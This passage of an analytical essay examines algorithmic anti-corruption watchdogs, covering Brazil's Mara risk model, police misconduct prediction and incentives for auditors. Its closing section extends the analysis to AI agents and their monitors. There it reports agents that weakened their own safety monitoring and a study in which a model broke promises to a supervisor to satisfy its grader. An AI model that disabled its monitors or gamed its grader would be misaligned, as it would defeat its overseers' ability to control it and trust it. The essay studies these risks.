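Favouritism need not be deliberate, as councillors may sympathise with people they know. If they were protecting useful allies, they should have been most lenient towards the mayors of large towns, and towards accounts from early in a mayor's term, which they could judge before the next election. Hidalgo and colleagues found neither pattern, although their measures were rough.

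The court's composition also mattered. Where the political appointees came from several parties, they rejected accounts at a rate about eight percentage points lower than career officials did. Where most came from the same party, there was almost no gap, perhaps because career officials were afraid to offend a united majority. If so, a few independent members can do little when everyone else belongs to the same party.

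The Brazilian results are also relevant to the American dispute about dismissals. Job security protects an inspector who finds something embarrassing, but it does not stop politicians from appointing someone who is unlikely to look. Brazil's councillors had very secure jobs and still favoured the party that had appointed them.

These councillors decided cases at the end of an audit, whereas a person who sorts a watchdog's alerts decides which audits begin. Favouritism could be worse at that earlier stage. A councillor who approves bad accounts must do so in a recorded decision, on evidence from professional staff. An official who ignores an alert often leaves no explanation, and can choose which alerts to ignore, whereas the councillors were assigned their cases by lottery.

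### Are citizen-run tools safer?

One possible safeguard is to let people outside the government run the software. *The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption* (Köbis, Starke and Rahwan, 2022) argues that the effect of an anti-corruption tool depends heavily on who uses it. To search for corrupt officials, a government needs access to bank records, property transfers and other private data. The same access lets it watch its critics, and a government that wants to stay in office has a reason to do so. Köbis and colleagues therefore expect government-run tools to strengthen those already in power, especially where courts are weak. Tools run by citizens, campaign groups or journalists can shift power the other way, because they let the public examine the government.

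Citizen-run tools include Rosie, a Brazilian bot that checks politicians' expense claims, and Dozorro, a Ukrainian portal that flags risky tenders and publishes them. Both mainly use data the government has already made public, so they are of little use for spying on private people.

The cases in this section only partly support the warning about governments. China has built the kind of data system that Köbis and colleagues describe, but the published cases show corrupt officials going to prison, not critics. The VA tool followed the administration's priorities, but its worst mistakes affected hospital equipment, not the president's opponents. The report about the EPA would fit the warning almost perfectly, but nobody has confirmed it. Brazil's audit lottery shows that a government can run a programme that politicians cannot easily direct at their rivals.

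The VA tool also contradicts Köbis and colleagues' claim, in the same article, that human decision-makers can't tamper with a process if no human takes part in it. DOGE's priorities were in the model's instructions, and removing the VA employees who reviewed the list would have given those instructions more influence.

Citizen-run tools protect mainly against manipulation of the criteria. If a government sets its own software to ignore a minister's favourite supplier, volunteers can still write a test that flags the supplier and publish the alert, so officials can't keep it secret. But governments decide what data to release, as Hungary did when it blocked automated downloads from its procurement website. They also decide how to respond to alerts. Rosie's volunteers had to send their findings to the house of Congress whose members they had flagged. In Ukraine, the number of checks officially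 based on civic associations' tips fell sharply.

Volunteers can be biased too. A group that supports one party could publish only the other party's expense claims. This is less dangerous than bias in a government tool, because rivals can analyze the same public data with their own software and the volunteers cannot arrest anyone. They can still damage an innocent person's reputation, and Köbis and colleagues warn that reporting schemes could turn into denunciation campaigns. More often, such projects gradually stop operating. A Nigerian system once let truck drivers report officials who demanded bribes at checkpoints, but by 2022 its website had disappeared.

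The VA case suggests a way to combine the government's better data with outside scrutiny. Lavingia had published a version of the code online, with Musk's approval, and a source gave ProPublica the code and the list of marked contracts. Reporters and procurement experts could then see both the instructions and their effects. Publication also led some contractors to write to Lavingia to ask how to keep their contracts from being cut. He saw this as a benefit of openness, but a firm could use the same information to make a wasteful contract look essential.

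## What changes when the system scores individual officials?

A buyer who receives a false alert about a tender can correct the notice or explain why the deadline was short. A false alert about a person is harder to answer, because nobody can prove that they won't take a bribe next year. The works director in the invented town can show only facts about past tenders, such as that one had three bidders. The score may also keep an official from being promoted long after people have forgotten where it came from.

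### How Mara ranks civil servants

Mara, an experimental model that Brazil's Comptroller General (CGU) developed in 2014 and 2015, estimates how likely each federal civil servant is to be corrupt. *Unfairness in AI Anti-Corruption Tools* (Odilla, 2024) reports that a CGU employee built it for a master's degree. CGU approved the project because the unit that vetted candidates for senior posts and supported investigations was understaffed. Brazil had about a million serving federal officials, and the unit mostly examined people who had already come to its attention through a complaint or a large police operation.

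*Modelos Preditivos para Avaliação de Risco de Corrupção de Servidores Públicos Federais* (Carvalho, 2015) describes a model whose features and results match Odilla's account of Mara. The model learned from 5,170 people in a government register of officials who had lost their jobs or pensions for misconduct since 2003, and from a comparison group of 285,620 others. Carvalho calculated 968 features from government databases, covering each person's pay and career, audit findings, disciplinary record, party membership, election campaigns and shares in companies. CGU's specialists chose to leave out personal details such as sex, education and marital status.

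After several rounds of selection, 32 features remained. The model adds up the coefficients of the features that apply to a person, plus a constant, and turns the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

risk score = e^z / (1 + e^z)

Having ever belonged to a political party adds 1.02 to z, which multiplies the odds by about 2.8. Joining a party would therefore raise an official's score from 10% to 24%. The final model treats all parties alike, so it does not single out the opposition, but it counts a lawful activity against everyone who takes part. CGU's specialists reasoned that political influence may affect party members' decisions more.

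A past disciplinary warning adds 10.9 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by more than 50,000. The figure is probably so large because hardly anyone in the comparison samples had received a warning. The official with the highest score in the test data, about 99%, had already been warned and suspended, and appeared in CGU's audit findings. An investigator could have identified this official from the personnel file without the model. One of Odilla's interviewees remembered that Mara did not count previous investigations, so CGU may have removed some of these features from the version it used.

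The strongest sign of low risk is having spent more than 28 years in the same post. This may partly be an artefact, because Carvalho measured time in a post up to the day the person left it. Someone dismissed after ten years can never reach 28, so the feature partly records the punishment the model is supposed to predict. The model also treats a maximum salary below about R$334 as a warning sign, but a figure that low probably reflects gaps in the pay records.

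### Why 81% precision could mean 2%

Carvalho reports that the model identified 85% of the dismissed officials and had a precision of 81%. But half the people in the test samples had been dismissed, while very few officials in the civil service are. The personnel database covered about 1.3 million serving officials, retired officials and pensioners, and 5,170 is 0.4% of that number.

Suppose that 40 of every 10,000 people belong to the group the model is meant to identify. With the error rates from Carvalho's final test, the model would flag 34 of them and about 1,930 others, so less than 2% of the people flagged would belong to the group. That is still four times the share expected from choosing people at random, and some of the 1,930 may be corrupt officials whom nobody has caught. But a flag would be a very weak reason to suspect any one person.

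Investigators would presumably start with the highest scores, where the model should do better, but even those scores are misleading. Assuming the model's scores were accurate in the original sample, where half the people were dismissed, a score of 99% meant a 99% probability of dismissal. If only 0.4% of people are dismissed, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 28%. Anyone who reads "99%" next to a colleague's name is likely to assume a much higher probability than that.

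### Corrupt, or merely caught?

Like other models that learn from past convictions, Mara counted undetected offenders as honest. It also counted officials who had been suspended or fined as honest. Odilla concludes that Mara indicates an official's risk of being punished for corruption, not necessarily of being corrupt.

Some agencies punish far more than others. Mara's first version focused heavily on a few of them, such as the social security institute, which has a high rate of punishment but also many staff exposed to bribes. In Brazil, officials investigate their own colleagues in disciplinary cases, and many told Odilla in earlier research that they were uncomfortable doing so. An agency whose staff protect each other therefore supplies few examples of corruption, and its employees look safer. U4's *Unlocking AI’s potential in anti-corruption* (2025) makes the same criticism and warns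 that relying on the rankings could create a false sense of security. Carvalho's final model does not use the name of a person's agency, but job type and pay level can act as substitutes for it.

A more basic problem is that some of the examples may be mislabelled. Odilla (2020), in *Oversee and punish*, counted 5,005 expulsions of federal officials between January 2003 and November 2014, of which 68.5%, or about 3,430, concerned corruption. Carvalho intended to label as corrupt only those dismissed under Brazil's law against improper conduct in office. Yet less than a year later, that group contained 5,170 people, which is much closer to Odilla's total for all expulsions. Unless the two researchers counted differently, Mara may have learned to recognise some people dismissed for other reasons, such as not turning up to work.

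The model also rates some junior management posts as risky, but not the top ones. CGU's specialists said this was because people in these posts often run regional offices and have a lot of freedom in their decisions. It could equally be because internal investigators seldom manage to dismiss anyone senior. The data cannot show which explanation is right, but if it is the second, the tool would steer investigators away from the most powerful officials.

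Leaving out sensitive details does not guarantee fair results either. In 2020 a team working for members of Brazil's Congress built Laranjômetro, a model that looks for women whom parties register as candidates only to meet a legal quota. The team trained it on 273,669 candidacies in earlier local elections, treating a result of at most one vote as the sign of a fake candidate. The model did not use race, but it still selected Black candidates more often than their share of the suspected fakes would justify, and it selected too many young, poor and less educated women. The team adjusted the training sample, reported the problem publicly and gave journalists a list of 50 names to check. The journalists contacted 20 of the women and confirmed three cases.

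CGU has been much less open about Mara. A person involved in its early use told Odilla that only a few people had access, and that a high score alone would not start disciplinary proceedings. During a special operation, users might check whether an official had links to the organisation under investigation and then request that official's declaration of assets. They discussed Mara's results orally with whoever had asked for them but left them out of written reports, because they knew readers might misunderstand the tool's purpose.

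This caution probably prevented some misuse, but it also kept officials from challenging their scores or even learning that the scores existed. Some CGU employees had never heard of Mara, and others worried that it was operating covertly. Odilla could not establish whether CGU still uses it. The idea has spread to the audit court of Brazil's Federal District, for which Vasconcelos (2021) developed a similar model. *Dataset for corruption risk assessment in a Public Administration* (Vasconcelos and Cavique, 2022) describes data that again combine sanctions, pay, political records and company ownership.

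### Predicting trouble in the police

American police departments have scored their officers for longer, usually with a different purpose. An early-intervention system collects records such as complaints and uses of force, and alerts a supervisor when an officer may need counselling, training or closer supervision. The older systems rely on thresholds, such as flagging anyone who receives three complaints in six months. Such a rule is easy to understand, but it applies equally to an officer on quiet day shifts and one who works every weekend in the busiest part of town. It also misses an officer with two very serious complaints.

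Carton and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events*, worked with the Charlotte-Mecklenburg police in North Carolina to replace the department's threshold-based system with a machine-learning model. The model used data on the officers, the situations they faced and the neighbourhoods they worked in to estimate who was likely to be involved in an adverse event, meaning a harmful incident the department wanted to prevent. It produced about 12% more true positives and 32% fewer false positives than the old system. If the old system had correctly flagged 100 officers and wrongly flagged 200, the new one would correctly flag 112 and wrongly flag 136. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, would rise from 33% to 45%.

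Using Chicago records, Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig found in *Predicting Police Misconduct* (2024) that misconduct was partly predictable, and that the predicted risk did not simply reflect measurement error or how active an officer was. Many officers at high risk of misconduct on duty were also at high risk of getting into trouble off duty, which suggests that some of them need help as well as discipline. A simple count of past complaints predicted less well than machine learning but cost less. Stoddard and colleagues calculated that even this crude method could target preventive help well enough for the programme to pay for itself.

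This last result matters for the officers' rights as well as the budget. An officer can check a count of complaints, and a union can argue about which complaints belong in it. A more complicated model makes the score harder to contest, so a department that chooses one should be able to say how many more incidents it expects to prevent.

Neither study tested whether officers behaved better after a model flagged them. Chicago's police have since piloted a data-driven support system developed with the University of Chicago, but the pilot's existence does not show that the system works. Comparing officers before and after a flag would be misleading, because a flag usually follows an unusually bad period and many officers would have improved anyway. A department could learn more by choosing at random which of two equally risky groups gets extra coaching first. If the first group then has fewer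 serious complaints than the second, the coaching probably helped.

### When the people being watched object

Tools that score individual officials can quickly meet resistance, as Truleo did in Seattle. The software transcribes audio from police officers' body cameras and rates how they speak to the public. Most departments record far more video than their supervisors could watch, so the software can find rude or threatening behaviour that nobody has complained about. Seattle's police department cancelled it after the officers' union objected to the surveillance of its members.

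The union's objection could be right even though the union had an obvious interest in keeping misconduct hidden. Officers who wear a camera know that someone may watch the recording after a shooting. Software that listens to every conversation on shift is much more intrusive, and it may pick up talk about illness, family or union business. A chief could also use it to look for critics, much as the unconfirmed report about US federal workers describes. Seattle could have met part of the objection by analysing only encounters with the public and letting officers see their own ratings. Cancelling the tool protected officers' private conversations but left most of the footage unexamined.

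French judges have much stronger protection. A law of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. A lawyer may read as many public rulings as they like, but it is a crime to use the names in them to work out, for example, which judges reject most asylum appeals.

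France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban that same month. It accepted that profiling judges could distort the justice system by exposing them to pressure or encouraging people to choose a court strategically. These fears are reasonable. A judge who knows that a newspaper will publish a ranking of lenient sentences may give a harsher one, and a rich company can afford better predictions than the tenant it is suing. Raw comparisons can also be unfair, since a judge who rejects 90% of appeals may receive the weakest cases.

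But the ban goes well beyond unfair rankings. The Brazilian study of favouritism among audit-court councillors depended on linking decisions to the people who made them. A similar study of French judges would probably be illegal, even if a lottery had assigned the cases and the researchers published no names. If judges in one court favoured a political party, outsiders would find it very hard to prove under this law. France could have protected judges from pressure more narrowly, for instance by banning commercial predictions about individuals while allowing approved research on groups.

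### What should a score lead to?

Officials give up some privacy when they take a public post. The public pays them, they can use force or spend other people's money, and many must declare their assets. Citizens therefore have a strong claim to examine what officials do at work, and that claim grows with the official's power. The claim is weaker for private conversations and lawful political activity, which is why party membership is one of the least defensible features in Mara. A minister's undeclared share in a contractor, by contrast, is a proper subject for scrutiny.

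Officials also have a right not to suffer for something they have not done. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits. It allows software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. This distinction applies well to Mara. An investigator can check whether an official owns a company that sells to their own office, but a high score based on party membership, salary and type of post is not tied to any particular act.

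How accurate a score must be depends on what the department does with it. Offering a stressed police officer counselling can be worthwhile even if most of the officers who receive the offer would never have harmed anyone, because a mistaken offer takes only a few hours of an officer's time. A score that is wrong that often would be unacceptable as grounds for suspension. Support can also become punishment if the offer stays on the officer's file and counts against a promotion, so a department that wants officers to accept help should keep those records from the people who make career decisions.

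A high score alone does not justify an inquiry. For an official who scores 99% on a model like Mara, a 28% chance of belonging to the dismissed group might justify comparing their filed declaration of assets with the property and company registers. This check is quick, and the official's colleagues need not know about it. If it finds an unexplained house or a hidden supplier, investigators have a reason to open a case, which should rest on that evidence. If it finds nothing, they should close the check and not repeat it every month just because the score is still high.

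Many scores should lead to no action because they depend mainly on who the official is, rest on wrong data, or only repeat a punishment the official has already served. An official who received a warning ten years ago cannot remove it by behaving well, so a model that gives the warning overwhelming weight turns a minor penalty into a permanent one.

An official can dispute a score or its use only if there is a record of the score, the features behind it and what people did with it. CGU passed on Mara's results orally, which kept a doubtful number out of the files, but a candidate who lost a senior post after such a conversation would have had nothing to appeal against. A written note, which the candidate could see once any inquiry was over, would also have made the investigators more careful about what they said.

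## What keeps the watchdog honest?

Take an official who would lose €300,000 if an auditor pursued an alert, and would therefore pay up to that much to have it dropped. The auditor would earn a €20,000 reward for reporting the case. An auditor who stays silent keeps the bribe but risks a €1 million penalty if somebody rechecks the file. Refusing pays only if

R + p × F > S

where R is the reward, p the chance of being caught, F the penalty and S the most the official would pay.

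With a 5% chance of a recheck, the minimum acceptable bribe is €20,000 + €50,000 = €70,000. Any bribe between €70,000 and €300,000 leaves both parties better off, so they will probably agree on one. With a 30% chance, the minimum rises to €320,000, which is more than the official can afford. The break-even point is a 28% chance of a recheck. It falls to about 22% if the official offers less after realising that a recheck would expose the fraud despite the bribe.

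These numbers are optimistic because p must cover every step from the recheck to the punishment. If the second auditor notices only half of the buried cases, the office must recheck 56% of files instead of 28%. The penalty may also be less than €1 million, since few auditors have that much to lose. If a ruined career costs an auditor €400,000, the break-even chance rises to 70%.

A larger reward would help, but an auditor who earns €290,000 for each case reported has a strong reason to invent cases, or to demand money from honest officials by threatening to report them falsely.

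Hurwicz similarly defined enforcement as successful when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them. He also pointed out that a normally law-abiding person may see no advantage in staying honest when everyone else is cheating. In an audit office where most people take bribes, colleagues are unlikely to report each other, which lowers p for all of them.

### Favours instead of cash

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) is the classic economic analysis of such deals. It considers three parties: a principal who wants information, a supervisor who collects it, and an agent whose work the supervisor checks. If the supervisor and the agent cannot trade favours in secret, the principal can pay the supervisor a fixed salary, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying. If they can, the supervisor's reports may become worthless. In Tirole's example, an engineer who samples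 a worker's output always under-reports the faulty pieces, and the two share the gain. If the principal has no other measure of quality, employing the engineer is pointless.

The favours are seldom cash, because cash leaves evidence. A defence contractor may later hire the civil servant who approved its work, and can always say it hired them for their talent. It may also take the blame for an official's mistake, or avoid criticising a bad decision in public. An auditor could drop the road tender in return for similar favours, without taking any money.

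Such deals depend on trust, since neither side can sue the other for breaking them. Tirole therefore argues that long relationships make collusion easier, and that organisations have good reason to move supervisors around or hire outsiders for short periods. His evidence is mostly anecdotes, such as those about French foremen who sided with their workers and senior civil servants who moved between organisations. Rotation also has a drawback, because a new auditor doesn't know which local firms belong to the same family.

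The principal and the supervisor can also collude against the agent. Tirole mentions this briefly, with the police and the courts as an example, and it closely resembles political steering. Rotation and higher rewards don't help, because the principal who sets them is one of the colluders. Tirole's remedy is strict rules that leave the supervisor little discretion. A rule that auditors must open the ten highest-ranked alerts would protect the opposition's mayors as well as the public, though auditors would sometimes have to open a file they knew to be harmless.

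### Paying auditors to tell the truth

The best test of these ideas comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The plants chose the auditors themselves and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

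*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers and the regulator changed this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. For two years, these plants had to use auditors whom the researchers assigned at random and who received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool. Engineering colleges that never audited such plants rechecked 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

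At the other plants, which were still under the old system, auditors reported that 93% were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% of the readings from rechecks were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, much like the Czech contracts priced just under 20 million koruna. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

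Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports the reduction as 28%. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

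The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator was also toughest on these plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases just above it. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where a serious penalty was likely. If that holds for procurement too, better auditing would achieve little in Ukraine while fines stay as low as $50.

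Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the reformed plants. An audit office can therefore get more honest work from the people it already has.

It is less clear which part of the reform mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues tested it as a package. The gap between the best and worst pay was only 17,500 rupees (about $350), far less than a factory would lose by closing, so by the formula above bribery should still have been possible. One likely explanation is that random assignment stopped plants from rewarding auditors by rehiring them, so a plant that wanted a false report had to offer money to a stranger. The accuracy bonus probably helped too, since reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees would have helped much without the rechecks. They cite a study of hospital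 purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

The reform cost roughly $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though these estimates are tentative. Tender audits may be harder to recheck than chimney measurements, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a specification is too narrow. The experiment also lasted only two years, and with more time the rechecking teams might have started to collude with the auditors.

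Gujarat adopted random assignment of environmental auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor regulators can choose who audits a particular firm. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) made random assignment the national rule for environmental audits, but left fees to later guidelines. If those guidelines let plants negotiate fees, auditors will again have a reason to please the plants they audit.

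### Which safeguards are worth the cost?

The safeguards people propose for algorithmic watchdogs address different failures, and only a few have been through a serious test.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rechecks of auditors' work | Bribed or careless auditors | A second team | Gujarat experiment |
| Random checks of unflagged cases | Gaming and blind spots | Fewer frauds found per audit | Brazil's audit lottery |
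| Owner outside the watched government | Capture | Weaker access to official data | Indirect |
| Open data for recomputing flags | Hidden changes to the rules | Lost privacy, easier gaming | Individual cases |
| Written reasons for dropping alerts | Favouritism in triage | Auditors' time | Proposal |
| Planted test cases | Buried alerts | Making believable cases | Theory |
| Protected funding | Slow starvation | Less pressure to spend well | Proposal |
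| Legal basis and right of reply | Shutdown in court, false accusations | Delay, warning to the guilty | Mostly legal argument |

An office can estimate what its software misses from a small random sample. If auditors open 100 tenders that the software passed and find none rigged, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of the others are. But if the software passed 10,000 tenders, each has only a 1% chance of being checked, which would not worry a bribed auditor. Deterring bribery requires many more rechecks, and the office should concentrate them on the alerts that auditors dropped. It can also vary the recheck rate with the size of the contract. With the same reward and penalty as before, a 3% chance of a recheck is enough to deter a bribe when the official would pay €50,000, compared with 28% when the official would pay €300,000.

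A supervisor could test the auditors with planted cases, made by copying old proven frauds and changing the names. These would go into the auditors' queue but stay off the public platform, so that real firms don't waste time bidding. An auditor who buries one alert in ten has an 88% chance of burying at least one of 20 planted cases. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper that recommends a similar test, in which the employer secretly changes something and watches whether the monitor reports it. But corrupt auditors are selective, and one who protects only the mayor's friends will report a fake fraud by a stranger, so some of the planted firms must look well connected. Honest auditors also miss things, so no one should be fired for missing a single planted case.

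Written reasons would make such selectivity visible. Ukraine's two newest indicators produced 4,195 flags in two weeks. Spending two minutes writing a reason for each would take about 140 hours, nearly a month's work for one person. Choosing from a short list of standard reasons, with a full explanation only for large contracts, would take less time. Auditors can lie on the form, but a false reason gives anyone rechecking their work a claim to disprove, which an unopened alert doesn't provide.

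Putting the software under an outside owner reduces the risk that the officials it watches will control it, as they could with Albania's Diella. But favouritism in Brazil's audit courts suggests that this is not enough if the same politicians appoint the new owner. The owner also needs a legal right to the data, or ministries can stop sending it.

Open data lets a journalist notice when official alerts about one supplier disappear. To recalculate last year's flags, outsiders need complete data in bulk, including old versions. Publishing records raises fewer problems than publishing every rule, but it still exposes some personal details and lets a cartel check whether its members are keeping their promises.

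A budget fixed for several years stops a minister from cutting an audit office's funds to punish it for an embarrassing report. The budget should cover servers and programmers as well as salaries. But a lazy office keeps its money too, which is a reason to make it publish what it did with its alerts.

A clear legal basis removes one excuse for switching a system off. China's Zero Trust, for example, faced the complaint that no law allowed it to search protected databases. A vague law may not be enough. A statute authorized SyRI, the Dutch welfare-fraud system, but a court in The Hague stopped it in 2020, partly because outsiders could not check how it worked. People flagged by a system should also be able to reply before anyone punishes them. An innocent buyer can often clear up a false positive in one email, but investigators should secure the documents before asking for an explanation,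 because a guilty buyer could use the warning to destroy them.

### Outsiders with their own software

Citizens' groups can check the government's watchdog by running their own. Transparency International Ukraine launched DOZORRO in 2016 to let people comment on tenders in Prozorro. Civic groups use it to find suspicious purchases and report them to buyers, auditors or the police. Because DOZORRO uses Prozorro's public data, its users could keep searching for bad tenders while the state auditors were arguing about their queue of alerts.

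Civic groups still depended on auditors to act, and between 2020 and 2022 the auditors cited the groups' tips less and less often. DOZORRO can publish a case that an auditor ignores, which at least makes the decision embarrassing, but it can't demand documents or fine anyone. It also relies on grants, so its donors have some influence over how long it survives.

Rosie, the Brazilian bot, had even less support from the institution it monitored. Operação Serenata de Amor, a volunteer project, built it in 2016. Rosie searched legislators' expense claims for anomalies such as unusually expensive meals and receipts from places too far apart to visit in one day. It then posted the suspicious claims on Twitter, where voters could ask the politician for an explanation.

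Few of the watchdog's findings became cases, probably mainly because the reports went to the legislative house itself, whose staff answer to its members. The claims were also small, and prosecutors who pursued a restaurant bill would have less time for larger cases, such as a rigged road contract. Members who padded their expenses risked only some embarrassment and having to repay the money, since they could call the claim a mistake and a receipt rarely proves otherwise.

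Rosie is no longer active. Its volunteers were unpaid for much of the work, and it is hard to sustain a project that must press an unwilling institution for every answer. The bot showed that a few programmers with public data could check thousands of claims. It might have led to more cases if an independent body had been required to answer each report within, say, 60 days.

### What does the law require?

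The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on such software, but much of the software falls outside it. The Act does not count a program as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so a program that only flags tenders open for less than seven days is not covered. The Act imposes its strictest duties on a list of "high-risk" uses, which does not include screening tenders.

The EU's AI Act often classes systems that score people as high-risk. Its high-risk list includes AI that employers use to evaluate staff or decide on promotions, and some AI that police and prosecutors use to profile suspects or assess the risk that someone will offend. A European agency could therefore run a tool like ALICE, which examines tenders, with few obligations under the Act. It would face many more if it used a model like Mara to vet candidates for senior posts, unless the Act's ban on predicting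 crime from profiles alone ruled the model out.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them for accuracy, document their data, and design them to keep automatic logs and allow human oversight. Agencies that use these systems must assign competent staff, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell employees that the system covers them. Public bodies must assess the effects on people's rights before they use a system. Anyone seriously affected by a resulting decision can demand an explanation. The logs would help an investigator find out what the software did, but the Act doesn't require an auditor to explain why an alert went unopened.

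These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here. The ban on crime prediction has applied since February 2025.

EU data protection law already restricts important decisions about people made entirely by software. Watchdogs mostly avoid this restriction because a person decides what to do with each alert, but that review offers little protection if the person approves everything. Neither law governs how agencies in Brazil, China, Ukraine or Albania use such software at home.

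### Does every guard need another guard?

Rechecking auditors brings back the problem of an endless chain of guards, since somebody must check the recheckers. Tirole calls independent checkers "not fool-proof" for this reason and asks, "Who will take care of the caretakers?" But the chain can end if several bodies can each expose the same fraud.

In the earlier example, an auditor who faces only a 5% chance of a recheck would accept any bribe above €70,000, which an official with €300,000 at stake can easily afford. Suppose instead that five separate bodies can see the alert and act on it, such as an audit office, a competition authority, a prosecutor, a newspaper and a citizens' group. If each would demand at least €70,000, silencing all five would cost at least €350,000, more than the official stands to lose. This safeguard doesn't require the five bodies to be especially honest or a sixth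 to watch them.

This works only if the official has to make five separate deals. If one minister appoints the heads of three of the bodies and sets their budgets, a single bribe or order to the minister may silence all three, and the total falls to €210,000. The five must also have access to the evidence, because the official doesn't need to bribe a newspaper that never sees the alert.

India's new audit rules fail this test despite the random assignment. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change appoints the agency that certifies the auditors and can dismiss it at any time. The ministry can also issue directions that auditors must follow, and one of its senior officials chairs the committee that supervises the scheme. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's is final, so an official could protect a friend's factory from an honest auditor.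 Auditors who disclose information about a project without permission commit professional misconduct, so they can't easily take the dispute to the public.

In Ukraine, the economy ministry, Prozorro and the State Audit Service all belong to the executive, so disagreements among them are less reassuring than they look. The Accounting Chamber, DOZORRO and journalists don't depend on the executive for their money or jobs, so their access to the data is especially important.

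Oversight can work even when the overseers are ambitious rather than virtuous. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own. Senior judicial officials outside this arrangement eventually set up a sting and had the corrupt staff arrested, at least partly to advance their careers and avoid blame. If their promotions had depended on someone taking a share of the bribes, the same ambition would have been a reason to leave the agency alone.

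## What does this suggest about using AI to oversee powerful people and other AIs?

Suppose the invented town replaces its works director with an AI agent, a program that can run a whole purchase by itself. The agent writes the specification, publishes the notice, compares the bids and prepares the contract for the mayor to sign. A second AI, the monitor, reviews everything the agent does and warns a person when something looks wrong. The monitor watches the agent as an algorithmic watchdog watches an official, and it can fail in many of the same ways.

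### When one company makes the agent and the monitor

The town may well buy the agent and its monitor from the same supplier. That company then has an interest in what the monitor reports, because every justified alert is evidence that its main product misbehaves. Albania's AKSHI, whose leaders are suspected of helping to rig its own tenders, is an extreme case of a builder with a conflict of interest, but an AI company can have one without breaking any law. If the monitor stops the agent twice a day and customers complain, an engineer can raise the threshold for stopping it and honestly believe that this only removes false positives.

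The company also has good reasons to want a monitor that works. The works director profited from the rigged road, but a company whose agent signs a ruinous contract loses customers and may be sued. So the conflict of interest should be mildest for failures that customers notice at once, and worst for those that outsiders would never discover or that would delay a valuable product.

An AI developer can also retrain the monitor overnight, which AKSHI's leaders could not do with human auditors. An outside body could check each change by running the old and new versions on the same records, as an auditor can with a changed procurement rule. But it would need a copy of every version, and companies guard their models closely. If it had to run the test on the company's computers, it would depend on the company to provide the right version.

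An AI agent may also interfere with the system that monitors it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Who has to act on a warning?

Ukraine's auditors rarely cited the software alerts in their queue. People who watch AI agents may have far more alerts to check. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 break the rules. A monitor that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other actions sends about 1,090 alerts, of which 90 identify real violations. At five minutes each, checking them all takes about 91 hours, so the company needs 11 or 12 people doing this full time.

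It can avoid some of this work by making the agent wait until somebody has checked the alert. A Ukrainian tender continues while auditors examine it, so ignoring an alert helps the buyer. If the agent has to wait, ignoring an alert only delays the work, so somebody soon has a reason to open it. But about 1,000 harmless actions a day also have to wait. The people whose work is held up will ask for a higher threshold or quicker approvals, and an employee who clears 500 alerts in an eight-hour shift spends less than a minute on each.

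It also matters who receives the alert. An engineer whose product is due for release on Friday is in much the same position as the works director who would have received the alert about the road. Someone who can stop the release, and whose bonus doesn't depend on it, should also see the alert.

### Models that learn to please their grader

AI models can pick up a habit in training that resembles the gaming of red flags. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what the developer wants, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards. The results look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, just as software that only counts bids can't distinguish a tender with two cover bids from a real contest.

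*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two by changing what a model believes. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one training run that included no safety training. They used invented documents to teach one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and to teach another copy the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

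The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In both cases it mostly did what it thought the grader rewarded, even though it thought OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over training. Before learning from any of the documents, the late version already broke the promise at a rate close to 87%.

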